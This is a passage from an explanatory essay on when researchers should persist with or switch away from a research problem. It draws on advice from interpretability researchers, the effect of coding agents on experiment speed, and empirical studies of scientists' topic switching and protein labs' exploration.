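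By Steinhardt's rules, the newcomer should first ask why the probe barely beats the baseline. A quick check is to read 100 of the answers and see whether the dataset correctly labels each one right or wrong. If 25 of the labels are wrong at random, a probe with a true accuracy of 78% would score only 64%, because 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.25 = 0.64. The baseline's true accuracy would be 74%, so the probe's lead would be 4 points instead of 2. The newcomer should fix the labels before deciding anything else.

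If the labels turn out to be fine, the newcomer still hasn't ruled out the approach, and being tired of it isn't a reason to rule it out. But Steinhardt's rules don't determine whether the problem deserves another month. Under Nanda's rule it doesn't, because a 2-point lead is not truly promising, so the newcomer should work out what they learned and move on. Under Schulman's, they should try the friend's idea only if it is quick to test and has a large upside. Otherwise they should save it for later and keep working on the probe.

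I think Nanda's answer is better in this case. A probe like this can take minutes to train, so the newcomer could have tried dozens of versions in two weeks. If each version had needed a three-day training run, they could have tried only about four, and Schulman's answer would be more convincing.

### Switching a whole agenda

Nanda's team has also made a much larger switch. In December 2025 they announced that over the previous year they had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to "pragmatic" interpretability, which means working on safety problems where they can measure progress on today's models. Their two main reasons were that models had become capable enough to show behaviour worth studying and that progress on complete reverse-engineering had been disappointing.

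One disappointment was the sparse autoencoder, a tool meant to break a model's internal activity into separate features that people can understand. The team spent most of 2024 on it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he didn't learn much in the first half of that year. The team was improving a score for how well the tool reconstructed the model's activity, without knowing whether a better score made the tool more useful. They learned more once they tried it on practical tasks. It was good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler methods beat it when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect.

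The team deprioritized sparse autoencoders but didn't conclude that they were useless, and it says it can't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would work with more time. In Steinhardt's terms, the team lost confidence in the approach without ruling it out, which can still justify switching when other work looks better.

The team's post also describes a project that a strict limit of two weeks, with one two-week extension, might have ended early. In work led by Christina Lu with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, researchers started from the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. They spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found a pattern in the model's activity that seemed to represent it. Nanda's team thinks Lindsey's group can work with looser limits because it has excellent research taste and early access to new models, where there is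 a lot left to find. The team doubts that many of its readers have these advantages.

### When AI writes the code

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, have made many ideas easier to try. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's remark from February 2026 that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Kahn (2026) reports that in September OpenAI described how it uses AI to speed up its research. Nanda had already noticed in 2025 that his trainees were getting much better within six months, and he attributed a good part of this to better language models.

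None of these accounts discusses switching problems, but the earlier toy example suggests how faster experiments could affect the decision to switch. After one failure, staying was slightly better than moving to a new approach that took three weeks to set up. If an agent cuts the set-up to one week, the chance of seeing signs of life after moving rises from 20% to 24%, against 21% for staying, so moving becomes the better choice. Agents can also speed up work on the current idea. If an implementation takes a day instead of a week, the researcher can make ten attempts in two weeks and leave with much better evidence. In both cases researchers should be willing to leave after fewer weeks, but not necessarily after fewer attempts.

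These savings are smaller when training takes most of the time, because an agent that writes the code in ten minutes may still have to wait a day for the run to finish. Agents can also repeat the same bug in every version, which makes the failures less informative. Nanda recommended in 2025 that researchers rewrite key experiments by hand before publishing if AI wrote most of the code. It would make sense to check the code just as carefully before abandoning an idea, since a bug can hide a good result as easily as it can create a false one.

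## What studies of scientists show about switching

Schulman's claim that switching too often is the more common failure is empirical. A good test would need a record of every project a large group of researchers started, including the ones they dropped. Most studies of scientists' careers use published papers instead, because large databases of papers already exist, but these databases omit projects dropped before publication.

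The studies below measure switching by the topics of published papers, so they miss the abandoned projects that would worry Schulman. They would not count a researcher as switching if he started ten projects in three years, left eight half-finished, and published two papers on the same topic, but they would count one who started two projects on different topics and finished both. The studies are therefore evidence about Schulman's claim only if people who drop many projects also tend to publish on scattered topics. That is plausible, but none of the studies tests it.

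### Changing topic from one paper to the next

In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2019), Zeng, Shen and colleagues analysed 3,420 scientists who had each published at least 50 papers in American Physical Society journals. For each scientist, they linked any two papers that shared a reference, then used an algorithm to cluster closely linked papers. They treated each cluster of more than two papers as a topic, and defined the switching probability as the chance that two consecutive papers by the same scientist belong to different topics.

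The most productive tenth of scientists switched less than average in roughly the first 12 years of their careers and more than average later. The tenth of scientists with the most citations per paper switched less at every stage. The main results were similar for computer scientists.

The early-career result is the most relevant to Schulman's advice, which he wrote for people starting out. But this measure also counts working on two topics in parallel as switching. A scientist who publishes on topics A, B, A and B counts as switching three times, even if they never abandoned either topic, while one who publishes on A, A, B and B counts as switching once. Senior scientists with large groups can easily work on several topics at once, which may be why the most productive ones seem to switch more.

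Zeng and colleagues suggest that some early switchers leave an area because it is uninteresting or too difficult. If so, the difficulty could cause both the switching and the low output. The following invented example has 100 young scientists, half of them working on problems that are too hard for them.

| Problem | Stayed | Switched |
|---|---|---|
| Manageable | 40 scientists, 6 papers each | 10 scientists, 5 papers each |
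| Too hard | 10 scientists, 1 paper each | 40 scientists, 3 papers each |
| Average papers per scientist | 5.0 | 3.4 |

The scientists who switched topics published less on average, even though switching tripled the output of those who were stuck. Zeng and colleagues nevertheless recommend that funders encourage young scientists to concentrate on their current topics. The correlation between switching and publishing less is too weak a basis for that recommendation, because it would look much the same if the scientists who switched had been right to do so.

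### Focus within a period, change between periods

de Rassenfosse, Higham and Penner (2022), in *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, compared researchers with themselves at different times, which removes lasting differences such as talent. They divided the careers of 29,197 biomedical researchers into three-year windows and measured specialization from the subject headings that professional indexers assign to each paper. If a heading appears on 30% of a researcher's papers but on only 1% of all papers, the researcher's ratio for that heading is 30. Researchers count as highly specialized if the ratios for their main topics are well above what chance would produce.

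An increase of one standard deviation in specialization was associated with about 25.7% more citations per paper. The gain was smaller for experienced researchers, falling in one version of the analysis from about 36% at the start of a career to about 22% after twenty years.

Part of this gain may come from familiarity, because people who keep publishing on one topic become known to the others who work on it and cite them. The authors consider this a likely explanation, especially early in a career, when a researcher has little reputation to carry over to a new community. Comparing researchers with themselves also doesn't remove the effects of a bad period. Someone whose main project collapses may spend the next three years publishing minor papers on scattered topics. Everyone in the main sample had published at least 100 papers, so the study doesn't cover researchers who focused on one topic,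 made no progress and left science.

The same analysis also found some support for switching, since researchers who changed their topics more from one window to the next received more citations in the new window. On a scale where 1 means the two windows had an identical mix of topics, a drop of 0.1 in similarity was associated with about 4% more citations. Someone who concentrates on one topic for three years and then on a different one would do well on both counts.

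*Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026), which reviews the conflicting findings in this literature, describes a 2015 study with a similar pattern. The scientists with the most citations had worked on diverse topics over their careers, but in only one or two fields at a time. Schulman's PhD looks similar, with some years on knots followed by some on running. However, de Rassenfosse and colleagues point out that researchers probably move towards topics they expect to do well, so the gain from switching may come from choosing a good new topic rather than from leaving the old one.

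Hill and colleagues are less favourable to changing direction. They describe a "pivot penalty", in which research has less impact the further it departs from its authors' earlier work. (Nanda uses "pivot" for a decision, but here it means a distance between papers.) In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer praises the paper's data and broad applicability but thinks it explores the benefits of pivoting too little. The reviewer also raises the timing of rewards as an alternative explanation and questions measuring distance by journals instead of fields. Journals are a rough guide to what someone is working on. A roboticist who starts using neural networks on the same problem will probably cite different journals, while one who switches from knot-tying robots to running robots may go on citing the same ones.

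Switching can also slow researchers down, which citation counts don't show. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,347 PhD applications to a large research university and measured how far each applicant's previous degree was from the programme they applied to. Among those who enrolled, students who had changed discipline were 10.7% less likely to graduate at any given point, so they took longer on average. Their publication and citation counts were similar to those of other students. Changing discipline requires far more relearning than changing project, so this delay is presumably near the upper end of what a switch causes. But the university may have admitted only the most promising of the applicants who wanted to change discipline.

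### When the field changes

In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and deep learning began to displace older statistical methods in machine learning. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published in the preceding decade at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences. They scored each researcher's persistence from 0 to 100 by how similar in meaning the researcher's papers from one year were to all their earlier ones.

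Before 2013, persistence had no clear relationship with citations. Afterwards, 10 more points of persistence was associated with a citation rank 1.77 percentile points lower, but also with about 0.28 more papers a year. When Bao and colleagues multiplied the number of papers by their citation rank, the product still rose with persistence.

The citation penalty was near zero until 2015 and then grew, so researchers who spent an extra year or two finishing old work lost little. The old topics' falling popularity explains only about a fifth of the penalty. In a separate analysis, Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar records before 2013. The more persistent researchers published about 0.84 more papers a year than their matches, and their citation rank differed by only one point, which could be chance.

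This is the only one of these studies that is mainly about machine learning, but its measure of persistence doesn't separate problems from approaches. A researcher who applied deep learning to an old problem counts as having moved away from earlier work, although Schulman would not call that switching. The penalty for persistence may therefore apply to people who kept using old methods, whereas Schulman's goal-driven research encourages people to try new ones.

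### Laboratories that recorded their failures

Far better records exist for a group of structural biology laboratories that worked out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins between 2000 and 2015. Their funder, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), required them to log every attempt. Zhuo (2022), in *Exploit or Explore?*, used these logs to follow 335,553 projects, one per protein, and 961,260 experimental trials. About 98% of the trials failed. 71% of the projects got a single trial, and fewer than 4% got more than ten.

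Every day a lab had to decide whether to try again on a protein that had failed or to start on another. This is much closer to Schulman's question than a comparison of published topics, because the data include the unsuccessful projects and show how much effort each one received. Zhuo found that a simple formula predicted the labs' choices well. It gives each possible trial a score:

score = expected reward + √(θ/j) − δ × (time since the project's last trial)

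Here j is the trial number, starting at 1. The square-root term is a bonus for exploring, scaled by θ. The bonus falls to half its initial size by the fourth trial and to one third by the ninth, because each trial leaves the lab less to learn. The last term, with δ above zero, lowers the score of projects the lab has not touched for a long time.

Zhuo then simulated the four largest labs with θ and δ set to zero, so they always ran the trials with the highest expected reward. They attempted 82% fewer projects, published 51% fewer protein structures and received 57% fewer citations. In the lab that Zhuo describes in most detail, output in the first simulated year was as high as before. It then declined as the lab used up the projects that already looked good and failed to discover new ones.

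A lab that doesn't explore may still switch projects readily, though. The simulated labs could drop a protein as soon as another looked slightly better, and in that respect they resemble the researcher Schulman warns about. The simulation shows that labs lose out by neglecting projects they know little about. It does not show that they would have lost as much by giving each project a few more trials.

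A later version of the study, *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff* (Zhuo, 2025), also simulated other policies. Explore-then-commit, which tries every option a fixed number of times and then concentrates on the best, would have increased one lab's total reward by up to 28%. Some labs were already using the best of the practical policies tested. With perfect knowledge of each project's chances, rewards could have nearly doubled, which gives some idea of how much good de-risking could help.

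The labs also differed in how long they stayed with a protein. The last two columns below are calculated from Zhuo's totals.

| Lab | Trials per project | Projects that succeeded | Structures per 1,000 trials | Structures per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 9.3 | 3.7% | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| Illinois | 2.1 | 2.9% | 13.9 | 10.1 |
| New Jersey | 2.2 | 1.8% | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| New York | 2.5 | 2.2% | 8.9 | 8.4 |

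The California lab persisted the most and had the highest share of successful projects, but the fewest structures per trial. The Illinois lab moved on quickly and did best for its money, while the New Jersey lab moved on just as quickly and did worst. The four labs had different equipment and proteins, and the New York records contain date errors, so the table isn't enough to determine how many trials a project deserves.

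Moving on also makes more sense in protein work than in machine learning, because a trial has several stages and a failure at any stage means starting again from the beginning. Even if one trial almost succeeds, the next on the same protein may fail at the first step. A failed trial leaves so little to build on that Schulman's case for finishing half-finished work hardly applies.

Switching was also easy for these labs. The four largest ran about 35 trials a day on average, using standard procedures, and the NIH managed the list of proteins they could choose from. Labs never had to formally abandon a project, and sometimes returned to one years later. Few individual researchers can switch so easily. The labs' experience is a good reason to give many ideas a quick first trial, as Nanda recommends for beginners, but weaker evidence about whether to leave a project that has taken months to set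 up.

### The missing projects

There appears to be no public dataset of abandoned machine learning projects. *Position* (2024), which argues for publishing more negative results, says that machine learning publishes positive results almost exclusively and that this makes the research community less efficient. But even if conferences accepted many more negative results, most of these would come from finished experiments, because few people would write up a project they dropped after three weeks when something else looked more exciting.

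Researchers' own records could fill part of this gap. If several hundred people looked back over their work, as Schulman recommends, and pooled the answers, they would at least learn how much time goes to half-finished projects. They still wouldn't know which mistake is more common, because nobody would know how the dropped projects would have turned out.

An experiment could get closer to an answer by having researchers who are undecided at the end of a sprint flip a coin to decide whether to stay or switch, then comparing the two groups' results a year later. If 30% of one group and 40% of the other produced something worthwhile, the experiment would need about 350 researchers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance.
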